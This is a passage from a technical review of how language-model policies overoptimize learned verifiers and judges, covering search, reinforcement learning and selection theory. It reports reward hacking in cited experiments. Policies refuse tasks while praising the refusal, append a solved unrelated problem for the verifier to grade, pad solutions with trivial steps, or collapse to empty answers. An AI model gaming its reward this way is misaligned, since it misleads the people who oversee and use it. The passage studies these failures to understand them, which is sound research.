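| Level 5 | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +8.1 | −46.1 | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +5.0 | −39.1 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The deficit was mostly larger on harder problems. Leaving a difficulty level out of training added 6 to 9 points to the deficit for outcome value models but only 1 or 2 for process verifiers, which were already doing badly. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels in Math-Shepherd, their source of step labels, hurt the process verifiers. So the comparison is not good evidence that step labels are worse in general.

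These deficits are not onsets of overoptimization. Independent sampling needs no verifier and its coverage can only rise with more samples, so search can fall behind just because its coverage rises more slowly. Coverage also doesn't measure how well the final answer is chosen. A user who wants one answer would still need a way to find the correct solution among 32, unless a program can check them, as it can for formal proofs.

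A second experiment comes closer to showing an onset of overoptimization. Yu and colleagues kept the number of surviving paths at eight and had the generator write more candidates. This raised the selection pressure at every step without increasing the number of finished solutions. Coverage did not improve and in some cases fell, most likely because of the verifier's errors. Accuracy can fall too, as it did in Snell and colleagues' beam search on easy problems.

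Yu and colleagues analyzed each failed search guided by an outcome value model. In 77% to 89% of these failures, the generator had written at least one partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but the search had discarded all of them. To identify these, the researchers completed each partial solution 4 or 16 times, so they will have missed some that rarely succeed. They didn't do the same analysis for process verifiers. They also didn't vary verifier size or the amount of training data, but suggest that increasing either might reduce the problem.

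Yu and colleagues reduced the problem without changing the verifier by using a softer selection rule, which picked survivors at random with probabilities that depended on their scores. At the softest setting, the best candidate is at most 11% more likely to survive than the worst, if scores lie between 0 and 1. This is close to ignoring the verifier, but it retained a usable path more often than keeping the top eight candidates did, by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on both sets of unfamiliar problems.

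Such a result is possible because the search needs only one good path among the eight it keeps. If a fifth of the candidates are sound, eight chosen at random will include at least one more than 80% of the time, but the verifier's top eight may be near copies of one another that share the same mistake. Joo and Klabjan therefore use a search that rewards high scores but penalizes candidates that resemble each other. With a Phi-3.5-mini generator and a budget of 64 on MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 66.4% to 70.2% using the same 1.5-billion-parameter verifier.

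Their results also show that accuracy in step-level search doesn't always peak at a small budget. Ordinary search with that small verifier was more accurate at a budget of 64 than at 16 in all eight combinations of generator and problem set, although one gain was only 0.1 points. Each surviving path had four continuations at both budgets, so the larger search kept more paths but the same fraction of candidates at each step.

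### Why early steps are harder to score

A verifier can check the whole argument of a finished solution, but after only a few steps it has to guess whether the approach will work. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter process verifier from the Qwen2.5-Math series at different points in a solution. The correlation between the verifier's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was lower still on most problem sets outside the verifier's training data.

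Across 23 problem sets, best-of-8 reached 72.7% accuracy using only the last step's score. Beam search reached 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search, which generates full continuations before scoring a step, reached 71.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both searches generated considerably more text. At least one of eight independent solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the verifier sometimes failed to select a correct answer that the generator had found.

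Cinquin and colleagues also tried a greedy search that keeps only the best candidate at each step. Its accuracy was 71.6% with 6 candidates and 71.2% with 20. Adding candidates beyond 6 evidently no longer helped, though the difference is too small to count as a decline.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Tree search did best as the budget grew, followed by beam search and then best-of-N. They used different verifiers and problems, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. If inaccurate scores for early steps are the main problem, a verifier that scores those steps better could make tree search worthwhile.

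### Different verifiers under growing search

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison of verifier sizes. It tests seven published process verifiers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in best-of-N and two kinds of step-level search, mostly with budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

Two of the verifiers, Skywork-PRM-1.5B and Skywork-PRM-7B, belong to the same series. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator, step-level search improved markedly with budget under both. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator, it improved under the larger verifier but stayed poor under the smaller one. This difference could mean that overoptimization starts later with larger verifiers, or that the smaller verifier is bad at every budget. The comparison also includes only one trained model of each size.

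Training could matter more than size. With the Llama generator, search guided by the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork verifier kept improving, while search guided by two 8-billion-parameter verifiers from the RLHFlow project did worse than a majority vote, even though both had started from the same Llama model as the generator.

The RLHFlow pair also shows how training data can create a bias that search then amplifies. The two verifiers have the same size and base model, but one was trained on solutions averaging 237 tokens and the other on solutions averaging 333. With the same generator and budget, search with the second verifier produced nearly twice as much text. In an example that Liu, Gao and colleagues examined, the first verifier gave high scores to short responses and the search ended in a wrong answer.

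Better labels seem to reduce errors at the top of the ranking. Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B started from the same base model, but the Qwen team used a language model to remove wrong steps that its automatic labels had marked as correct. On MATH-500, the Skywork verifier's top-scoring solution was less accurate than a majority vote over the same solutions, at 83.0% to 85.8%, depending on how the researchers combined the step scores, against 86.8%. The Qwen verifier's top-scoring solution was about as accurate as a majority vote, at 87.4% to 87.8% against 87.6%. Liu, Gao and colleagues credit the cleaned labels, which is plausible, though the two training sets also differ in other ways.

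The largest size difference within the Qwen series is between the verifiers with 7 and 72 billion parameters. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator, the larger verifier raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 88.0% to 91.0%. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 36.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. These figures use the best search method for each case, so they show that the larger verifier is more useful but not where accuracy peaks with either one.

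A smaller study suggests that the training method matters more as search widens. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) built verifiers from Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them in beam searches that kept four paths and tried 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. Its method combines step labels with final-answer labels, and its lead was clearest with the larger base model and wider searches. At 12 continuations, it beat a verifier trained only on final answers by 4.9% on both problem sets. Verifiers trained on guessed step labels did much worse, and their accuracy varied more with search width. The widest search had only 48 candidates per step, so the study left most of the range where a decline might appear untested.

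## What happens when a model is trained against verifiers of different strength?

When developers use a verifier's score as a training reward, a stronger verifier usually makes the model's true score peak higher and start falling later. A verifier's strength depends on its size, the labels it learned from, and whether it reasons before scoring, so overoptimization can begin at very different times with verifiers of the same size. Most experiments use only one training run per verifier, even though the onset can vary widely between runs with identical settings.

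Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning can make an answer the verifier overrates more common each time that kind of answer earns a high score. Suppose such answers start at 1 in 100,000, and each training step raises their odds by 5%. They would make up half of the policy's output after about 236 steps. If a better verifier overrated only 1 answer in a million, this would take about 283 steps, just 47 more. If the verifier instead overrated the original answers by less, so that their odds grew by 2.5% per step, it would take about 466 steps. In this simple model, making overrated answers rarer delays overoptimization much less than reducing how much the verifier overrates them. Real training is less regular, partly because the policy has to write such an answer by chance before any update can reinforce it.

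### Judges from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the decline came later with larger reward models, but their largest proxy had only 3 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with larger and more recent models. They trained non-reasoning judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples scored by the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b.

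The researchers used these judges to train three policies that already followed instructions: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each run used GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on prompts the judges had not seen. The gold judge then scored checkpoints from each run on another 1,000 prompts.

Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained against. The gold judge's scores showed that every policy ended in severe reward hacking, even with a 14-billion-parameter training judge. Larger training judges generally delayed the hacking and led to a higher peak score from the gold judge.

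Liu and colleagues describe this as a general tendency without fitting a law to it, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not its rate, such as the number of steps gained for each doubling in size. Testing three policies partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs, since a trend that appears across several policies is less likely to be luck.

Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point also failed to prevent the hacking. So did giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of criteria written by the gold judge. The rubrics made the judge more accurate on ordinary responses, but policies still learned to exploit it.

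### Judges that reason before scoring

With judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters that wrote out their reasoning, the policies' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly. Gold scores kept rising for longer with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge than with a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses doesn't explain the difference. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

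| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

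The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but was among those that failed. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite outcomes. They differed in their training, as only one had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning.

Longer reasoning by the judge also helped. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, whose reasoning averaged 43 tokens, 200 tokens and 982 tokens. Policies trained with the 43-token judge reached high proxy scores sooner than those trained with the 200-token judge, and showed more reward hacking. Policies trained with the 982-token judge had the best gold scores on average.

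Size still mattered among the reasoning judges. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold score peaked higher than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then declined. It did not decline with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges.

The high gold scores came from responses that refused the task and described the refusal as a good response. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all of the roughly 100 outputs they read from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The gold judge kept accepting it even after the team rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, was also fooled, preferring this policy's output to a baseline model's about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of difficult requests.

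A user would have put the peak much earlier, whether or not the new exploit counts as a change in the shape of the curve. It would perhaps be near the start of the rapid climb, but nobody can say exactly where without human ratings of the checkpoints. Liu and colleagues attribute that climb to the policies discovering an effective strategy.

One possible explanation is that the reasoning judges picked up the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Consistent with this, policies trained with judges that hadn't copied the reasoning earned high scores from their own judge but not from the gold judge. But GPT-4.1 was fooled too, so copied weaknesses can't be the whole explanation. Some ways of misleading a judge probably work on many language models.

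### A weak and a strong judge using the same rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak judge with a strong one on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric of weighted criteria. The training judge decided whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

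The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, the weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the judges' decisions but did not influence training. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and measured how many all three panel members rejected.

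| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Science criteria wrongly credited before training | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New medical credits that the panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New science credits that the panel rejected | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200 | 0.316 at the last checkpoint, still rising |

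The policy trained against the weak judge had lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain by step 450. Overoptimization had not begun under the strong judge by the end of training, so the experiment gives only a lower bound on its onset there. The shares of rejected credits are also conservative, because a credit counted as rejected only if every panel member rejected it.

The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made similar kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion or were only roughly on topic, and they gave credit for points that the response never stated. The strong judge made fewer of these mistakes, which may have been enough to keep the policy from exploiting them more and more during these runs, but a longer run might still have led to a decline.

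The weak judge's own scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so they couldn't be used to detect the onset. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need a panel. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. Tracking it could help a developer stop training near the onset, although the method has the same limits as the rubric.

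The two judges differ in training as well as size, and gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model. Before choosing them, Mahmoud and colleagues tested several other candidates on responses from the untrained policy. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, compared with 92.1% for the 120-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, although it has more parameters than the smaller gpt-oss. Training policies against the two gpt-oss models would have been a much cleaner test of size, but the main experiment used only one of them.

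Even the strong judge's result is good only if we accept the rubric as the goal. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare responses without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model to the trained policy, on 78.4% of prompts according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained policy had gained mostly in completeness, while its factual accuracy, concision and relevance had declined. Measured by these rubric-free comparisons, the true score could have peaked much earlier or never risen.

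### Judges that predict whether code will pass

Programming tasks allow a firmer check because researchers can run the code. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. In two of the runs, a language model read the code and predicted which tests the code would pass. The researchers then ran the policy's code on 90 other problems to measure its true score, which is the average share of tests passed, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

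| Source of the training reward | Best true score | Step of best score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 39 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.871 | 179 | 0.869 |
| Running the tests (average of four runs) | 0.900 | 209 | 0.884 |

The untrained policy scored 0.487, so training against either judge improved it. Gupta and Joshi classify the run with the smaller judge as a plateau, but its true score fell by 5 points after the peak while the judge's scores kept rising. This is consistent with overoptimization, although the judge's scores came from the training problems and the true scores from different problems.

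The run with the larger judge shows no clear onset of overoptimization. Its true score fell by only 0.2 points after its peak at step 179, less than the 1.6-point average drop in the runs that used real tests. Some drop is expected, because the highest point in a noisy series is usually followed by lower ones. The results therefore show an early peak at step 39 with the smaller judge and no convincing decline with the larger one, rather than a delay in onset from step 39 to step 179.

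The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than Qwen3-4B does, so which judge is larger depends on whether size means total or active parameters. Both judges recognized over 90% of the tests that the code passed, but Qwen3-4B was more likely to predict a pass when the code would fail. Plesner and colleagues caution that each judge scored the output of a different policy, so these figures don't cleanly compare the judges. They also ran each judge only once.

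Their experiments with artificial errors suggest that the kind of error matters as well as the number. If a faulty verifier reverses every test result for a whole group of answers, GRPO's comparison within the group points in exactly the opposite direction. Let A be the correct signal and p the chance of a reversal. The average signal is then

(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A.

With p = 0.1, the average signal is 80% as strong as it would be without errors, but it still points in the right direction. In practice, errors of this kind at a rate of 10% lowered the best true score only from 0.900 to 0.891. Flipping each test result independently with the same probability lowered it to 0.854.

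With the same policy, runs with artificial errors at this rate reached their best scores late, between steps 209 and 249 on average. Scores peaked earlier under the 4-billion-parameter judge, possibly because the policy learned what kind of code that judge tends to overrate. It couldn't have learned to cause the artificial errors, which were random. A larger judge could therefore delay the onset of overoptimization without being much more accurate overall, if it made fewer mistakes that the policy could learn to repeat.

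### Process verifiers as rewards

Step scores give the policy more ways to raise its reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) compared two verifiers built on the same 14-billion-parameter base model and trained on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the dataset's labels, while the other, uPRM, used no labels. To train uPRM, the method marks the steps of several solutions as correct or incorrect and uses the base model's probabilities to score how plausible each set of marks is.

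The supervised verifier and uPRM were almost equally good at choosing the best of eight solutions, averaging 60.0% and 60.1% accuracy across three sets of mathematics problems. But they behaved very differently when used as rewards in a 532-step training run.

| Policy | Supervised verifier | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 steps | No sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred steps | No sign of hacking |
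| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed around step 30 | Hacking began around step 100 |

The researchers ran each combination with three random seeds, which makes this comparison more reliable than most. The two verifiers were the same size and had nearly identical accuracy under light selection, so neither factor can explain the result.

After collapsing, policies trained with the supervised verifier wrote empty or very short answers, which the verifier scored highly. This is probably an extreme case of process verifiers' bias toward short solutions. The Qwen2.5-7B policy exploited uPRM by writing one correct opening step and then stopping.

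Gadetsky and colleagues then tested whether the labels or the training method caused the difference. They trained a third verifier with the ordinary supervised method but replaced the dataset's labels with uPRM's judgments. The Qwen2.5-7B policy no longer collapsed into empty answers, but it still exploited the verifier by writing the whole solution as a single step. The researchers conclude that the pattern of labels largely determines how a policy hacks the verifier. They didn't vary the amount of data, so the test can't show whether more labels of either kind would delay the onset of overoptimization.

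When the researchers added a reward for correct final answers on 10% of the problems, all three policies still hacked the supervised verifier, and in one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy the collapse came earlier. Stopping training before the collapse worked better, so a verifier with an early onset can still be useful if the developer can detect the onset. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's last checkpoint before the collapse averaged about 46% on the three problem sets, compared with 43% for the same policy trained only on checked final answers.

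How the developer turns the verifier's output into a reward can matter too. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained 14-billion-parameter process verifiers that output their judgments as text, then used them to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy. The policy learned three kinds of exploit.

The model's most damaging exploit was to add a different problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. The verifier graded the added problem instead of the real one and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. Strict rules on answer format prevented this.

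The other two exploits depended on the reward formula; the verifier was the same size in both cases. In one version, 40% of the reward came from the share of steps that the verifier marked as correct. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one has a share of 75%, but splitting the three correct steps into twelve raises it to 92% without improving the reasoning. Policies learned to pad their solutions with trivial steps. Another formula divided the step reward by the number of steps, and policies learned to put the whole solution into a single step.

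Rahman and colleagues also describe a collapse after 150 steps, but in a run without a process verifier. The policy was rewarded for agreeing with the most common of its own 16 answers, and it learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Training against a verifier that explained each judgment raised the policy's average accuracy on three problem sets to 41.1%, compared with 34.0% for a verifier that gave only the judgments. This adds to the evidence that written reasoning helps, although the judgment-only verifier was slightly better at finding errors in a fixed test, scoring 67.5 against 65.7. The policies' accuracies were measured at the end of training, so they don't show when overoptimization starts.

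### How much the onset varies between runs

Because the policy samples its answers at random, an exploit that appears early in one reinforcement learning run may appear much later in another. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured this variation in 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 policies with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs contained deliberate loopholes in the way the code was tested, not learned verifiers. The paper defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers exploited a loophole. This step may come later than the peak in the true score.

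One experiment tested how predictable the onset of overoptimization was by running eight training set-ups ten times each. For each set-up, the ten runs were repeatedly split into two groups of five, and the median onset in one group was used to predict the median onset in the other. The average error was 23.5%, even though the two groups had identical settings.

If the onsets follow a bell curve, an error of that size implies that single runs vary around the typical onset with a standard deviation of about 40%. Suppose one verifier's typical onset is 50% later than another's, and learned verifiers vary as much as these loopholes did. With one run each, the better verifier would fail first about a quarter of the time. The difference would reach twice its standard error with about eight runs per verifier.

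The training set-up can matter as much as the verifier. Deng and colleagues found that changing the selection and order of prompts from the same pool let training run 96.6% longer without hacking. Moving from easy problems to harder ones made hacking worse, and sampling more answers per problem made it start sooner. Two studies that report different onsets for verifiers of the same size may therefore differ only in their training set-up.

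The policy's initial rate of hacking predicted the onset poorly, and some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach it. Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the onset by tracking how often each kind of answer is rewarded and how this changes the next batch. From ten runs of the smaller policy, it predicted the larger policy's median onset with an error of 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs. Nobody has yet shown that the simulator works for learned verifiers, whose flaws are less clearly defined than a loophole in a test.

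Whether a policy collapses when trained against a learned verifier can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. If every run has a 50% chance of collapse and an experimenter compares two equally good judges with one run each, exactly one run will collapse half the time.

Some of the results above are too large or too consistent for this kind of variation to explain easily. Gadetsky and colleagues used three seeds, and Liu and colleagues saw the same general trend with three policies. Mahmoud and colleagues found that wrong credits increased under the weak judge in both subjects, and again on medical questions with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The gap between Plesner and colleagues' two judges is also large, but it comes from only one run per judge. It is still uncertain how much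 of these differences comes from verifier size, and how far a modest increase in size would move the onset of overoptimization.

Few experiments repeat their runs, in large part because of the compute required. Eight runs for each of two verifiers would take about 1,000 GPU-hours in the set-up used by Plesner and colleagues. The same test would take over 120,000 GPU-hours with the reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues, which occupied as many GPUs as the policy training.

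## Do better verifiers only postpone the decline, or change its shape?

In theory, a better verifier could delay the same collapse until after more optimization, make the decline shallower, or prevent it entirely, but most experiments stop too early to show which happened. The formulas that researchers have fitted to overoptimization can't distinguish these cases, because each formula gives every reward model a curve of the same proportions. In a more exact theory for problems with right and wrong answers, the result of heavy selection depends on how reliable the verifier's very highest scores are, which average accuracy barely reflects.

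### One curve for every reward model

The two laws that Gao and colleagues fitted have coefficients *a* and *b* that depend on the reward model. To compare shapes, measure optimization as a multiple of the onset, x = d/d*, and the gold score as a fraction of its peak, R/R*. For best-of-N, a = 2b·d* and the peak height is b·d*², so R = d(a − b·d) becomes

R/R* = 2x − x².

For reinforcement learning, a = b(1 + ln d*) and the peak height is b·d*, so R = d(a − b·ln d) becomes

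R/R* = x(1 − ln x).

Both coefficients have cancelled.

| x | KL as a multiple of the onset | Best-of-N, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 9 | −3.00 | −0.30 |

Under the best-of-N law, any reward model loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence at which overoptimization begins. Under the reinforcement learning law, this happens at 7.4 times that divergence.

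A larger reward model therefore stretches the curve as well as delaying the decline. Going past the best-of-N peak by a distance δ in d lowers the score by b·δ², and b is smaller for larger reward models, so the same overshoot does less harm. But the score does not level off under either formula, and Gao and colleagues note that the *b* term implies an unbounded loss if optimization continues forever.

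A good fit is weak evidence for that prediction, because the best-of-N data ended at d = 3.2. For a reward model with its onset at d = 2.5, this is only x = 1.3, where the score should have fallen about 7% below its peak. Over such a short range past the peak, a parabola fits almost any smooth peak, including one that later flattens out.

The power law that Gao and colleagues tried for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·d^γ), could have tested for a change of shape. In the same units it is

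R/R* = x(1 + γ − x^γ)/γ.

With γ = 1, this formula is the best-of-N law, and as γ shrinks to zero it becomes the reinforcement learning law. A smaller γ means a slower decline. If γ changed steadily with the size of the reward model, size would change the shape of the decline. Gao and colleagues don't report whether γ changed this way.

None of these laws can hold for accuracy, which can't go below zero. If accuracy starts at 50% and peaks at 60%, the best-of-N law predicts −30% at x = 4.

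### Accuracy and the ROC curve

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability p, and a verifier accepts every solution that scores above a threshold. The true positive rate T is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and the false positive rate F is the share of incorrect solutions it accepts. Lowering the threshold from the very top traces the ROC curve from T = F = 0 to T = F = 1.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that best-of-N accuracy on one problem depends only on p and this curve. Best-of-N fails when the highest-scoring solution is wrong. Any of the N solutions could be that one, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. For a random wrong solution, the share F of wrong solutions that score above it is uniform between 0 and 1. Each of the other N − 1 solutions must score lower, which has probability

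ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

Adding up the ways to fail gives

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

When N is large, only the highest scores matter. Let s be the ratio T/F at the very top, which is the slope of the ROC curve where it leaves the origin. A very strict threshold lets through correct solutions in proportion to p·s·F and wrong ones in proportion to (1 − p)·F, so accuracy approaches

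ps / (ps + 1 − p).

With p = 0.3, the limit is 81% for s = 10 and 18% for s = 0.5. At s = 1 it is 30%, no better than taking the first solution. A limit of 95% on this problem would require an s of about 44. If some correct solutions outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

The same theory shows when accuracy must fall as N grows. If higher scores always mean better odds of being correct, the ROC curve is concave, and Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N accuracy then never declines. A decline requires a range of scores in which answers are less likely to be correct than in some lower range. This is why accuracy levels off rather than declining with the perfectly calibrated proxy in the theory of training data.

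### A much better verifier with the same collapse

A verifier's average accuracy can improve a great deal without changing s. In a hypothetical example, two verifiers each sort solutions to a problem with p = 0.3 into a low band, a high band and a tiny top band. For both verifiers, the top band holds 0.1% of the correct solutions and 0.2% of the wrong ones, so s = 0.5. Verifier A puts 70% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones in the high band, while verifier B puts 90% and 5% there. The chance of ranking a random correct solution above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is 75% for A and 92% for B.

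| Samples N | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 59% | 85% |
| 100 | 53% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 18% |

B's peak is 27 points higher, but its decline starts only slightly later, at 15 samples instead of 13, and both verifiers end up worse than no selection. Shrinking the top band tenfold without changing its mix would postpone the collapse to about ten times as many samples. Removing the decline would require an s of at least 18 in B's top band, which is the ratio of correct to wrong rates in its high band.

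Real scorers can also be good at judging their highest-scored solutions on one kind of problem and poor at it on another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers, on solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Picking the solution with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when a language model judge accepted or rejected solutions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same rule was correct on about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

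Dorner and colleagues checked their formula on a few GSM8K problems, with 1,000 scored solutions to each, and the predictions closely matched simulated best-of-N. They estimated the ROC curves from the same solutions they used in the simulation, so the match confirms the algebra more than it tests how well the formula predicts new results. On one problem, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. On the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3 verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few samples and noticeably different accuracy with more. The researchers prompted these models to score solutions rather than training them to do it.

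A verifier's accuracy up to a given N provably puts almost no limit on its accuracy at larger N. If a verifier's accuracy levels off below 100%, then for any N there is another verifier whose curve matches it as closely as you like up to N and then goes to 100%, and a third whose curve matches it just as closely and then goes to zero.

The theorem is consistent with Gao and colleagues' successful best-of-N forecast up to 60,000 samples. The forecast's success shows only that those reward models kept changing smoothly over that range, not that the early data guaranteed they would. A blind spot that appears once in a million samples would have changed neither the early data nor the forecast.

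### Is the decline inevitable?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines when selecting outputs by a proxy score must eventually lower the true score. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the generator's outputs and defines r(u) as the average true score at that percentile. The expected true score under best-of-N is then the average of r(u) with weights N·u^(N−1), which concentrate near u = 1 as N grows.

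Their classification uses the slope of r at its two ends. If r rises at both ends, selection keeps helping. If it falls at both, any selection hurts. If r rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the true score climbs and then declines. If r falls at the bottom and rises at the top, the true score declines and then climbs, which they call reward grokking.

In one toy example, a better verifier only postpones the decline. A response at the verifier's percentile u has a true score r(u) proportional to u^12·(1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile. Under best-of-N, the true score is highest at about 12 samples and then falls towards zero. Replacing 12 with any exponent k puts the onset at √(k(k + 1)) samples. With k = 99, r peaks at the 99th percentile and the onset comes at about 100 samples. The peak height is 0.68 in both cases, on a scale where the best response scores 1. At y times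 the onset, the true score is close to 4y/(1 + y)² of its peak in both cases, so about a third is left at ten times the onset. The verifier with k = 99 stays reliable over more of its range, which allows about eight times as many samples before the decline begins, but the peak height and the shape of the decline relative to the onset barely change.

Khalaf and colleagues also claim that the true score can change direction at most once. The claim is too strong, because the proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N. Suppose 20% of solutions scoring below the median are correct, 80% of those between the median and the 99th percentile, 30% of those between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and 90% of those above that. Best-of-N accuracy rises to 76% at N = 7, falls to 33% near N = 450, and reaches 90% by N = 100,000. Their classification would count a smoothed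 version of this example, with r rising at both ends, as steady improvement.

On some individual problems, the gold score probably falls and later recovers, as it did on Gao and colleagues' riddle about something full of holes, but averaging over many problems may hide these reversals.

A decline is inevitable with enough sampling if outputs at the very top of the proxy's range have a lower true score than best-of-N reached with fewer samples. If an imperfect verifier's highest scores are its most reliable ones, there is no decline to postpone.

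### A ceiling with no decline

A verifier that only accepts or rejects has no highest scores to exploit. Suppose it accepts a random solution with probability A, and the system picks at random among the accepted ones or gives no answer if there are none. Iyengar shows that the chance of a correct answer to one problem is then

precision · (1 − (1 − A)^N),

where precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. This rises with N and levels off at the precision. With few samples, the system does nearly as well as it would with a verifier that never accepted a wrong solution, because the loss from false positives is at most N times the false positive rate. The ceiling only becomes visible later.

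*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar plateau under a limit on how far the selected output may move from the generator's distribution. As the limit loosens, the shortfall from the ideal policy eventually stops changing, at a level that depends on T − F and on how often the generator is right.

The selection rule can change the shape of the curve even when the verifier stays the same. In the invented example, suppose a system chose at random among all the solutions in verifier B's high and top bands. Its accuracy would level off at 88%, whereas best-of-N falls to 18%. The top band is so small that its errors have little effect when the system doesn't favor the highest scores.

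Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, measured such a ceiling with programs. They had models write solutions to short tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks until one passed the original unit tests, then checked that solution against a much more thorough set. False positives have the same effect here as with a learned verifier, although the tests are not learned. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's first-try accuracy.

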